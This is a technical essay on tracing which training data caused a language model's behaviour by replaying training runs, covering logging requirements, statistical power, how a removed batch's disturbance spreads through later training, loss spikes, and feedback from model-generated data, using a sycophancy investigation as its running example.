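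Many programs use several worker processes to load data, and the number of workers can change the result. According to PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025), each worker's seed is its number plus a base seed, which the program draws from its main generator by default. The main process shuffles an ordinary indexed dataset, so the number of workers affects only the random changes that workers make to examples, but with a streamed dataset it can also affect the order of the examples. PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader Tutorial* shuffles 12 numbers with a fixed seed and divides them into batches of two. The last three batches are (2, 10), (3, 1) and (11, 6) without workers, but (4, 10), (3, 11) and (1, 6) with two workers.

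A loader that saves its position usually needs the same setup to restore it. PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader* by default counts the batches it has delivered and skips that many after a restart. It collects this information from all the workers of one training process, but not from other processes. NVIDIA's Energon loader saves one file for each group of GPUs that shares a stream of data, and stops with an error if a group's file is missing. If the whole directory is missing, it restarts from the beginning of the data and only logs a message.

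A small change to the data can alter the whole replay. Suppose a user asks the company to delete one of the 10,000 conversations in update 52. Shuffling the remaining 9,999 with the original seed can produce a completely different order, so one missing row could change every batch. A stored list of example IDs would limit the change to the missing row, which the investigator could then leave out of both replays. Changes to the filtering code cause a similar problem. The Energon loader finds its place partly by reprocessing earlier examples, which fails if the filter now rejects different ones.

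Even with all this information, the same seed can give different results in a different software version. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual code changes or platforms, even with identical seeds. It also warns that some libraries create their own NumPy generators, which the usual seeding command does not seed. AMD recommends logging the complete configuration and environment of every run.

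### Additional inputs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers during training, a reward model or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the training data therefore doesn't exist before the run. Checkpoints from Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning software include the weights, optimizer state, learning rate schedule and progress counters, but the software treats text generation as having no state to save. It doesn't save checkpoints by default.

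Regenerating the same answers is difficult without batch-invariant kernels. In tests by LMSYS, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials with the server's ordinary kernels and only one in its deterministic mode. That mode also accepts a seed for each request, so a developer who used it and logged the seeds could recreate even randomly sampled answers from the same weights.

Otherwise the investigator needs the stored text. slime, a reinforcement learning framework, stores generated answers with their rewards and the results of automatic checks. vLLM's documentation describes a related framework, vime, which can save generated data and later run only the training part, so the model's inputs stay fixed. These features are meant for debugging, but the same files would allow an identity replay. A deletion replay raises the separate question of whether to reuse the stored answers or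 have the changed model generate new ones.

The scores and tool results need storing too. A reward model can score old answers again if the company has kept that exact version and its software. People asked to rate the same answers again may give different ratings. If the model searched the web during training, the same search may now return different pages.

The log also has to contain some of the probabilities used in training. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply a token's contribution to the update by a ratio, within limits:

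$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $a$ is the generated token, $s$ is the text before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current weights, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under the weights that generated the text. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that the generating program and the training program can compute different values of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ even with identical weights. The average difference was small, but for some tokens the logarithms of the two values differed by almost 1, a factor of about 2.7.

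Some programs use the generating program's value and others recompute it. In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the average reward eventually fell to nearly zero with recomputed values and to about 0.4 with the generating program's values. It stayed around 0.93 when both programs gave identical probabilities. Each run generated its own answers, so the difference might be smaller in a replay with fixed text. An exact replay still has to use the same kind of value as the original run, so if the original run used the generating program's values, the replay needs a stored copy of them.

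### What can be recovered

Missing information doesn't always rule out an exact replay.

| Status | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The program can compute it again | Dropout and shuffling from a known seed; scores from an archived reward model | Exact replay remains possible |
| Another system recorded it | Generated answers in debugging files; human ratings in a database; tool results in server logs | Exact replay remains possible if the records are complete and in order |
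| Nobody can recover it | Web pages that have changed; ratings that someone overwrote; the order of batches when workers delivered them as soon as they were ready | Only an average effect is measurable |

An investigator can sometimes guess a missing setting. If nobody chose a seed, the run may have used the default, which is 1234 in AMD's configuration for Megatron training. The number of workers is usually small, so the investigator can try every likely value. A wrong guess about the data order will normally change the loss within a step or two, so the investigator can quickly rule it out by comparing the replay's loss with the original curve. Only a full identity replay can confirm that a guess is right.

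Lost choices also don't matter if they came before the checkpoint where the replay starts, because the saved state already contains their effects.

### Comparing averages instead of single runs

If some random choices made after the checkpoint are lost, the investigator can run several identity replays, each with new random values for the lost choices and everything else as logged. The standard deviation of their results, $s$, measures the noise floor. The investigator then runs the same number of deletion replays and subtracts the average identity result from the average deletion result. With $n$ replays of each kind, the standard error of this difference is $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

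Noise from the seed alone can be surprisingly large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of reasoning questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured by then, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports similar variation in safety. The harmfulness score of a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

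Some measures of the same models can be much noisier than others. Across Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three seeds, the typical reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words, while the share of answers in the wrong format ranged from 3% to 41%. The company therefore has to measure the noise in sycophancy directly, and it could need far fewer runs if it found a steadier measure of sycophancy.

### How many runs are enough

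The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $d$, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. To meet it, $d$ must be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the derivation, which amounts to

$$d = 2.8\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 2 \times 2.8^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

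Lehr (1992) proposed this in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* as a rule simple enough to memorize. The rule is slightly too optimistic for small experiments. When it gives 6 runs per arm, the actual chance of detection is 72%.

Suppose sycophancy varies by $s = 4$ percentage points between identity replays, and the company wants to detect an effect of 2 points. Then $d = s/2$, so the company needs $16 \times 2^2 = 64$ runs per arm, or 128 in total. The table shows the compute required for the company with daily updates, whose replay from day 100 takes 890 GPU-hours.

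| Effect sought | Runs per arm | GPU-hours, suspect on day 100 | GPU-hours, suspect on day 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = s$ | 16 | 28,500 | 640 |
| $d = s/2$ | 64 | 114,000 | 2,600 |
| $d = s/4$ | 256 | 456,000 | 10,300 |

At $3 per GPU-hour, detecting an effect half the size of the noise floor costs about $340,000 for day 100 and $7,700 for day 360. One pair of exact replays for day 100 would cost about $5,300. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a stricter standard, a 90% chance of detection. They calculated that they needed about 11 runs per arm for their largest effect and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, and they could not afford either.

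Testing each model more times does not replace additional training runs, because it averages out only the noise in the tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) applies the same calculation to repeated tests of AI agents, where 9 runs per agent are enough to detect a 2% improvement if the results vary by 1.5%. Repeating a test takes much less compute than repeating months of training.

The calculation also depends on a good estimate of $s$. From three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated 4.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about 10 runs before choosing the final number. Even then, if the results follow a normal distribution, the true spread could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The required number of runs grows with the square of the spread.

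Pooling several experiments gives a better estimate of how much results vary between runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) pools five repeated runs of one training configuration with pairs of runs from 15 others. The company could similarly pool its identity and deletion replays, if both vary by about the same amount. For large models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead using the variation in score among the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute. This variation is probably too low to use for attribution, because those checkpoints share almost all of their history.

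Sharing random choices between the arms can reduce the number of runs. For each new seed, the investigator runs one identity replay and one deletion replay and takes the difference. By Lehr's version of the rule for a single group, this requires $8(s_D/d)^2$ pairs, where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the two results in a pair have correlation $\rho$ and the same spread $s$, then $s_D^2 = 2s^2(1-\rho)$, and the number of pairs becomes

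$$n = 16\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

With $\rho = 0.75$, 16 pairs would be enough instead of 64. This saving disappears if removing the batch makes the two runs diverge so far that their results are no longer correlated. Speck and Shepard used matched runs in their experiment with eight seeds.

### An average effect and the deployed model

If the 128 replays show a drop in sycophancy of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 3.4 points. This estimates the average effect over possible runs, not the effect on the deployed model.

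Suppose the batch raises sycophancy by 8 points in a quarter of the possible runs and has no effect in the others. The average effect is 2 points, but the effect on the deployed model was either 8 or 0. More runs would narrow the error bar around 2 but wouldn't show which of the two effects the deployed model had. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on memorization of private data, makes the related point that one pair of models trained with and without an example gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average effect.

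The replays can still give some clues about the deployed model. If the batch matters only in some runs, the identity replays will probably vary more than the deletion replays. The company can also compare the deployed model with the identity replays. If the identity replays average 30% sycophantic answers with a standard deviation of 4 points and the deployed model gives 45%, the deployed model is an unlikely result of the logged training. The company should then look for an unrecorded restart, a changed dataset or a hardware fault before blaming the suspect batch.

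## One run's exact answer and how a removed batch spreads through training

Even if the identity replay matches to the last bit, the replay effect may reveal little about the content of the suspect batch. Removing a batch changes the weights slightly, so the model computes a slightly different gradient on every later batch. Part of the final difference comes from what the batch taught the model, and the rest comes from this disturbance, which later training can amplify. Removing a batch of unrelated text might have caused a similar disturbance.

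A model with one weight can show this. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{4}(w^2-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$ and $w=-1$ and has a local maximum at $w=0$. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step changes $w$ to $1.5w - 0.5w^3$. A weight that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 after about 14 steps, and one that starts at −0.01 reaches −1.

Suppose the suspect batch moved the weight from 0.01 to −0.01. The original run then ends at −1 and the deletion replay ends at 1, so the replay effect on $w$ is 2, a hundred times the change the batch made. That number is correct, and a second replay would reproduce it exactly. But any other batch that moved the weight by −0.02 at that point would have had the same effect.

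### One changed row in 32 training runs

Speck and Shepard replaced one row of text at step 200 in otherwise identical runs and measured both the learning and the disturbance. Each of their 32 models was a GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each seed had four runs. Three of them received a new row of 1,024 tokens, only 194 of which differed between the three versions. One version described Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. Another described an invented Beatles pianist named Gizmo Harrington, and the third consisted of random keyboard characters. The fourth run, which they call the twin, kept the original row.

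Speck and Shepard matched the two prose passages closely. Each passage changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2% of the gradient's length, and the sizes of the two changes differed by 0.14%, so their initial pushes were almost equal. Because the learning rate had just reached its peak, the row had as large an effect on the weights as the schedule allowed.

At step 249, the drop in loss was 0.039 nats for the pianist and 0.044 for the drummer, which means that a model gave each token of the passage it had seen a probability about 4% higher on average. (A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms.) At the last step, 9,535, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093, and neither was distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.25$ and $p = 0.71$).

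How much these null results mean depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time. At the end of training, this minimum was 0.025 nats for the pianist and 0.079 for the drummer. The experiment would very probably have detected the pianist effect if it had stayed at 0.039, so this effect did fade. The evidence of fading is weaker for the drummer, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect that stayed at 0.044, well below the 0.079 minimum.

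The tests were less sensitive at the end because the effects varied more across seeds by then. The reported statistics imply that the standard deviation across seeds rose from about 0.009 nats at step 249 to 0.022 at the end for the pianist effect, and from 0.011 to 0.069 for the drummer effect. An investigator with a single seed would have seen a clear effect at step 249, but at the end would have computed an exact number whose sign depended largely on the seed.

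Meanwhile, the weights moved further apart. The table covers the runs with the pianist passage. The loss differences are average absolute differences between each run and its twin on the same training batch, at the nearest reported step.

| Step | Distance between the weights and the twin's | Difference in training loss | Effect on the passage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 249 | 1.38 | 0.0063 | 0.039 |
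| 299 | 8.72 | 0.0101 | |
| 5,049 | 219.7 | 0.0018 | |
| 9,535 | 236.9 | 0.0014 | 0.0095 (not detected) |

The difference in training loss was 0.0008 at step 200, fell to 0.00007 by step 210, and then grew more than a hundredfold over the next 70 steps. Someone who stopped measuring at step 210 would have concluded that the disturbance was dying out.

By the end, the changed runs were an average distance of 235 from their twins, while two twins with different seeds were 533 apart. Replacing one row in one batch therefore moved the weights 44.1% as far as starting from different random weights and using a different data order. The choice of text made almost no difference to the distance. The results for all three versions, which included prose and random characters, were within 2% of each other at every checkpoint.

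To check whether the models also behaved differently, Speck and Shepard mixed the weights of two models in 21 different proportions and measured each mixture's loss on unseen text. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss rises above the straight line between the two models' own losses. A low barrier suggests that both models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. The average barrier between a changed run and its twin was 0.148, which is 3.0% of the 4.93 average between twins with different seeds.

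Before training any of the models, Speck and Shepard chose as their main comparison whether the drummer and pianist passages led to different barriers. The barriers differed by 0.0068, far below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032. Loss on unseen text differed by 0.0004, also below its minimum detectable effect of 0.0013. These results cannot rule out differences smaller than those minimums, or differences in behavior that neither measure captures.

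Speck and Shepard therefore warn against measuring a training example's influence by the distance between weights. X's comparison of removal rules also showed this problem.

Their experiment covers one model size, one dataset, one insertion step and one pair of prose passages. The drummer passage was also true and the pianist passage false, so the design could not separate the effect of truth from that of a familiar name. They added the passage measurements after seeing the main result and describe them as exploratory. Each run takes almost ten hours of computing, so they would use future computing time for more pairs of passages rather than more seeds.

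### Why the unchanged twin was a poor comparison

Speck and Shepard judged what the pianist model had learned by comparing it with the drummer model. Comparing it with its twin would have led to the opposite conclusion, even though that seems more natural because the twin saw neither passage. At the end of training, the largest difference between a changed run and its twin was on a passage the changed run had never seen. This difference was 0.052 nats, had the same sign for all eight seeds, and remained significant after correction for nine tests.

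A changed run differs from its twin in a whole row of 1,024 tokens, so the difference between them includes every effect of replacing that row. Two changed runs both lack the original row, and their new rows share the 830 tokens outside the passage. Subtracting one run from the other cancels the effects common to both, which don't come from the passage. Speck and Shepard attribute these common effects to drift, but some may be real learning from the 830 shared tokens, since the researchers scored each passage inside the same row.

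An ordinary deletion replay has the same problem, because the original model serves as the twin. The difference between the replayed model and the original includes any effects that removing almost any batch would have had. A second replay that leaves out an unrelated batch would be a better comparison. Subtracting one replay from the other still leaves the part of the disturbance that varies from one removal to the next, so a single pair of changed runs is not enough.

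### How much a tiny change can grow

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the smallest change that would make two training runs diverge. They trained an image classifier twice, identically except that one starting weight differed by the smallest amount the number format allows, about $5\times10^{-10}$. After three passes through the data, one model classified 41% of test images correctly and the other 31%. By the end of training, both reached about 90%.

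They then repeated this with 100 models, changing a random weight each time. On average, two finished models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. When they instead varied the starting weights, the data order and every other source of randomness, the figure was 10.7%. For a small language model, the two figures were 17.7% and 17.4% of predictions. In models with a single layer, however, the tiny change did not alter any predictions.

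Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points, even though the models gave different answers to a tenth of the questions. This is a reason to average over many prompts when doing attribution. Any disturbance could change whether the company's model flatters one user, but the share of flattering answers across a thousand prompts should be much steadier.

The timing of the change also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) altered a copy of a network once, at a chosen step, then trained the copy and the original with identical data and random choices. In an image classifier, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a loss barrier between the finished models. The same changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the network's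 starting weights to produce a barrier.

These results fit those of Speck and Shepard, who changed the data 2% of the way through training and found a low barrier. The results also show that the one-weight example at the start of this section is too simple. In that example, the difference grew by about half at every step until the weights neared ±1, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially.

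Summers and Dinneen found that delaying the randomness protected runs much less. They trained 100 models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the randomness vary, and the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as before. Kwok and colleagues made one change and measured barriers, while Summers and Dinneen kept changing the random choices until the end and measured accuracy. Removing one batch is closer to the single change. Removing examples scattered over hundreds of steps disturbs the run repeatedly, so it may be more like the continuing randomness.

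Update 40 in the company's history changed a model that had already finished pretraining. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, so the disturbance should usually stay smaller than in Speck and Shepard's runs. But more pretraining did not always help. When Kwok's team fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, the version with the most pretraining was the least stable on two of five tasks. Fine-tuned language models also showed little or no correlation between weight distance and loss barrier, although the two were closely related in image classifiers. The company therefore can't estimate the size of the disturbance from the weights and has to measure it in the behavior it cares about.

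### Loss spikes that depend on the state of the model

Sudden jumps in the training loss are a real case of a batch mattering in one run but not in another. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe how the loss spiked dozens of times when Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022. The engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches, no spike occurred. Molybog and colleagues conclude that an interaction between the data and the state of the training run caused the spikes, not the data alone.

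Skipping batches is evidence that they mattered only if the spike would have returned had they been kept. In some runs it does return. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a spike near step 200,520 in the training of its largest model. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times without getting past the spike. Training continued only after the run went back to step 200,000, which suggests that the checkpoint at step 200,500 was already part of the problem.

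*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* reports two training runs that differed only in the random seed, one with a loss spike and one without. At the peak of one spike, the model's loss on a single token was 610 nats. Replacing the token before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7 nats. The text was ordinary prose about a war commemoration, with nothing that a search for bad data would flag.

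*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of the language model Ling, also attributes spikes to specific interactions between data and optimizer state. So when Ling's training program detects a spike, it skips the update and puts the data back into later batches at random. A replay of such a run would have to remove the suspect data from those later batches too.

But the content of the data can still matter. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open language model OLMo 2, found many long repeated sequences of tokens in the batches where spikes occurred. A given sequence could cause a spike with one data order but not after reshuffling, or in a larger model but not in a smaller one. But removing such sequences throughout the dataset made spikes less frequent on average. A developer who tested one sequence in one new run could have found no effect and wrongly kept them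 all.

### The run that happened or the average over many runs

Whether the skipped batches caused the PaLM spikes depends on whether we consider only the actual run or the average over possible runs. In the actual run, they were a cause if the spike would have occurred with them, even though the same batches were harmless later. If we average over possible runs and a batch causes a spike in only one rare state, we should assign it almost no blame.

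Wang and colleagues' definition takes the first view, since it keeps the order and timing of the actual run. They criticize influence functions partly because these use only the finished model and so cannot separate an example's effect during pretraining from its effect during fine-tuning. If update 40 made the company's model sycophantic, that is still true even though most other runs would have stayed harmless.

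This standard can count too many batches as causes. A phone call that delays a driver by a minute may be necessary for a later collision, although such calls do not generally cause collisions. Similarly, if a run is so unstable that changing one weight removes the flattery, removing almost any earlier batch might remove it too. Each of those deletion replays would be exact, and each would seem to identify a cause.

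Averaging over seeds avoids this, because accidents of a single run tend to cancel. Li and colleagues used such averages to check their attribution method, LoRIF, against real retraining. They chose 50 examples at random from a set of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one small GPT-2 model on all the data and 50 more models, each without one of the chosen examples. This took $50 \times (1+50) = 2{,}550$ training runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting weights and data order, and deleting an example left the later batches unchanged. For each removed example, they averaged the change in loss on each test passage over the 50 seeds.

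This average is a suitable target for a method that ranks training data for future use, because a ranking from one run may not transfer to the next. Computing it is practical only for small experiments. At 890 GPU-hours per replay, 2,550 runs would cost the company with daily updates about $6.8 million.

An average can also hide an important effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that researchers should study how data changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They found images with a similar effect in a set of handwritten digits and confirmed it by retraining. Similarly, a dataset could leave average sycophancy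 unchanged while making a badly sycophantic model more likely.

To explain the deployed model, the company still needs the replay effect in the run that produced it, but it also needs a way to tell whether the content of update 40 was responsible for that effect.

### Random removals and repeated measurements

The company can test this without changing the seed by removing the same amount of unrelated data, as Nautiyal did as a control. Nautiyal made one such removal per seed, but the company needs several, each in its own replay, to see how widely the results vary.

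Suppose the company makes 19 such replays. If the suspect batch were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest drop in sycophancy of all 20 removals. If its removal produces a larger drop than any of the 19 controls, that is evidence at the usual 5% level that the batch differs from them. With only four controls, the suspect batch would have a 1 in 5 chance of producing the largest drop.

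The control batches should match the suspect batch in everything except content:

- They should contain the same number of examples and tokens, and the investigator should remove them under the same rule.
- They should come from about the same point in training, so that the learning rate and the time left for the disturbance to spread are similar.
- If possible, they should change the gradient by a similar amount, as Speck and Shepard's two prose passages did.

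If the suspect examples are only part of a day's data, the company can draw the controls from the rest of that day. If it suspects all of day 100, it can use the 19 nearest days as controls, removing one per replay, after checking them for flattering answers. This would take about 17,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly 51,000 dollars. For suspect data from day 360, control replays about as long as the suspect data's own replay would cost only about 1,100 dollars in total.

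Another possible control is to keep all the data and change one weight in the starting checkpoint by the smallest possible amount. If sycophancy then changes as much as it did in the deletion replay, the run is so unstable that the replay effect is poor evidence about the batch. If almost nothing changes, the company still needs the random removals, because removing a batch disturbs the weights far more than this tiny change does.

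Measuring the difference between the two runs at several steps helps to separate learning from disturbance, and it requires little extra computation. The deletion replay passes through every intermediate state anyway, so the investigator only has to save some of them and test each against the original run's model at the same step. Soon after the suspect batch, the runs have had little time to drift apart, so most of the difference still comes from what the model learned from the batch. If the original checkpoints are too far apart, the identity replay can supply the missing ones.

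| Effect soon after the batch | Effect in the finished model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, larger than in the controls | The batch taught the behavior, and later training did not erase it |
| Yes | No | The batch taught the behavior, but the effect faded or later data taught the same thing |
| No | Yes, similar to the controls | Later training amplified an ordinary disturbance |
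| No | Yes, larger than in the controls | The batch probably changed what the model learned from later data |

The last case needs the most care because a batch can prepare a model to learn something later without changing its answers at the time. The company could test this by removing the later data that seems to have taught the behavior, first with the suspect batch in place and then without it. If the suspect batch has an effect only when the later data is present, the two acted together.

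## When the model's own behavior shaped its later training data

Every deletion replay described so far trains on the later data exactly as logged. That is right if the later data would have been the same without the suspect batch, but a model often helps produce its own training data. It generates the answers scored during reinforcement learning, it may write its own fine-tuning examples, and users rate and reply to its responses. A suspect batch can then affect the finished model both by changing the weights directly and by changing the data collected afterward.

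Suppose update 40 taught the company's model to flatter. Users rated the flattering answers highly, and updates 41 to 60 trained on those ratings. A deletion replay that skips update 40 still trains on those same ratings in the later updates. The replayed model may therefore flatter almost as much as the original, and the company could wrongly conclude that update 40 didn't cause the flattery.

A frozen-log replay reuses all later training data as logged, including data the model produced. In a regenerated-data replay, the changed model produces its later training data again.

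### One weight that writes its own data

The one-weight model shows how far apart the two replays can be. As before, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$, the learning rate is 0.5, the first batch is 2, and the second is the suspect batch, 10. This time the third and fourth batches each equal the model's current weight, as if the model had written them.

| Step | Original run | Frozen-log replay | Regenerated-data replay |
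|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x=2$, $w=1$ | $x=2$, $w=1$ | $x=2$, $w=1$ |
| 2 | $x=10$, $w=5.5$ | skipped, $w=1$ | skipped, $w=1$ |
| 3 | $x=5.5$, $w=5.5$ | $x=5.5$, $w=3.25$ | $x=1$, $w=1$ |
| 4 | $x=5.5$, $w=5.5$ | $x=5.5$, $w=4.375$ | $x=1$, $w=1$ |
| Effect on $w$ | | −1.125 | −4.5 |

The frozen-log effect is −1.125, the same as when the last two batches were both 2, because each logged batch halves the difference between the two models whatever the batch's value. With regenerated data, each model trains on its own output, so the difference stays at −4.5, and the frozen-log replay misses three quarters of it.

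The gap between the two replays can also be large when only part of the data comes from the model. If each later batch is the average of the current weight and the number 2, a regenerated-data replay keeps 75% of the difference at each step, while a frozen-log replay keeps 50%. After ten such steps, the effect is about −0.25 with regenerated data and −0.004 with the frozen log.

### Splitting the effect in two

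Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, gives a general account of this problem and compares two targets, replay and conditional intervention. Replay holds the later data fixed. Conditional intervention keeps the history up to and including the suspect batch, reduces or removes the batch's effect on the weights, and lets the changed model collect its own data from then on. Because the new data depends partly on chance, conditional intervention is defined as an average over everything that might have followed.

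Let $c$ be one possible continuation, meaning a complete sequence of later data. The original model would meet it with probability $Q(c)$ and the changed model with probability $Q'(c)$. Training on $c$ gives a final measurement of $f(c)$ with the suspect batch and $f'(c)$ without it. The average effect of removing the batch is then

$$\sum_c Q'(c)f'(c) - \sum_c Q(c)f(c) = \sum_c Q(c)\,[f'(c)-f(c)] + \sum_c [Q'(c)-Q(c)]\,f'(c)$$

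The first sum on the right is the average frozen-log effect over all the continuations that could have followed from the original model. The second comes from the shift in the data. In the one-weight example, the two sums are −1.125 and −3.375. Rege proves the corresponding result for a very small change in the batch's weight, where it follows from the product rule.

If the later data doesn't depend on the model, $Q'$ equals $Q$ and the second sum is zero. An update history that uses only books and fixed datasets therefore needs no regeneration. The first sum is still an average over continuations, but a company's log contains only one.

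### An example where the two effects have opposite signs

The data shift can even reverse the sign of the effect. Rege proves this with a two-armed bandit, a learning problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, and learns from the rewards. Rege measures the program's final probability of choosing arm 1.

The program starts with a 25% chance of choosing arm 1. Arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 almost always does. A reward raises the log-odds of the chosen arm by the learning rate divided by the probability the program had given that arm, so rewards for less likely choices cause larger updates. The program happens to choose arm 1, receives a reward, and raises its chance of choosing that arm to 50%. It then makes one more choice.

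Rege's proof covers a range of settings. The table uses a 95% chance that arm 0 gives a reward and a learning rate of 2 in the second round. Removing the first update leaves the program at 25% when it makes its second choice.

| Second round | Chance, original | Chance, first update removed | Final probability of arm 1, original | Same, first update removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward | 50% | 25% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
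| Arm 0, reward | 47.5% | 71.25% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Arm 0, no reward | 2.5% | 3.75% | 50% | 25% |

The first reward made arm 1 much more likely, mainly by leading the program to try it again. The original program ends with an average probability of 51.2% of choosing arm 1. When the first reward is removed and the later data is regenerated, the program chooses arm 1 only a quarter of the time in the second round and ends at 27.5%. Frozen-log replays without the reward keep the original chances for the second round and end at 51.6%, so the reward wrongly appears to have made arm 1 slightly less likely.

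For a small increase in the first reward's weight, Rege's formulas give a rate of change of −0.012 under replay and +0.246 under intervention. The deletion effects have the opposite signs because deletion removes weight instead of adding it. Rege's main text explains the reversal with an unrewarded choice, but an unrewarded choice changes nothing under this update rule. The proof in the appendix uses the rewarded choice.

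### What the logs cannot reveal

Rege proves that more frozen-log replays would not always supply the missing part. This is true even if an investigator knows the probability of every continuation in the original training and the result of replaying each one with the suspect batch at any weight.

The proof constructs several environments that look identical to this investigator. In each, the model trains on one last data point, either 0 or 1, and its final measurement equals that number. In the original training, both values are equally likely. A frozen-log replay always ends at the logged value, so it shows zero effect from removing the suspect batch. But the environments react differently to a changed model. Without the batch, the chance of a 1 could fall to 12% in one environment and rise to 88% in another.

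Similarly, the company's logs of how users treated a model that flattered them may not show how the same users would have treated one that flattered them less.

Rege also identifies a case in which the logs are enough. The model must influence later data only through its choices, with known probabilities, and the same choice in the same logged situation must always have the same chances of each outcome. The original model must also have had some chance of making every choice the changed model might make. The investigator can then weight each logged continuation by

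$$\Lambda(c) = \prod_s \frac{\pi'(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

where $a_s$ is the model's choice in situation $x_s$ at later step $s$, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the probabilities that the original and changed models gave to it. The bandit meets these conditions. Its continuations with arm 1 get a weight of $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, and those with arm 0 get $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$. Applying these weights to the frozen-log results gives 27.5%, exactly the regenerated answer, without any new choices.

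For a language model, each token is a choice, so the product can become extremely small or large. If the changed model gives every token of a 500-token answer a probability 1% lower, the weight for that answer is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007. An update contains thousands of answers, and their weights all multiply together. The formula also averages over many possible histories, and a single log would give a very noisy estimate of that average.

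Human users may also break the conditions. The formula still holds when a user's next question depends on earlier conversations, as long as the log contains them. But if the company trains on only 1% of its conversations and keeps no record of the rest, the other 99% can still change what users ask and how they rate the answers.

### When a frozen log is close enough

The bandit's learning rate of 2 is extreme, since one reward can take the program from 50% to 98%. Rege shows that in the two-armed bandit the gap between the two targets shrinks with the square of the learning rate. With a constant learning rate $\eta$ and $N$ remaining rounds, the bound is

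$$\text{gap} \le \frac{L\,(N\eta)^2}{16\,c^3}$$

where $c$ is a lower limit on the probability of either arm and $L$ limits how fast the measured quantity changes with the policy. The result also requires $\eta \le c/(1-c)$. For a fixed number of rounds, halving the learning rate cuts the bound to a quarter. But halving it gains nothing if training then takes twice as many rounds. With $c=0.2$, $\eta=0.01$ and $L=1$, the bound is 0.0008 for one remaining round and 7.8 for a hundred, which is useless for a probability. A low learning rate is therefore weak reassurance for a long update history.

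Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, tested how much the data shift matters. They define the effect of removing a training sample in reinforcement learning to include the resulting changes in later data collection. They estimated this effect with and without a term for those changes, then compared both estimates with the effects measured by actual retraining, in which the changed model collected new data. For one simulated robot, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.192 with the term and 0.191 without it. For another, it was 0.218 in both cases.

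These results suggest that the data shift was small in those tests, but they covered only two training rounds, which allows just one new round of data collection. Correlations near 0.2 also mean that both estimates left most of the variation unexplained, so a real contribution could easily have gone undetected. Liu and colleagues prove a bound under which the data shift stays small relative to the direct effect, but it assumes that the learning rate falls steadily after the suspect sample. They say the shift need not be small in general.

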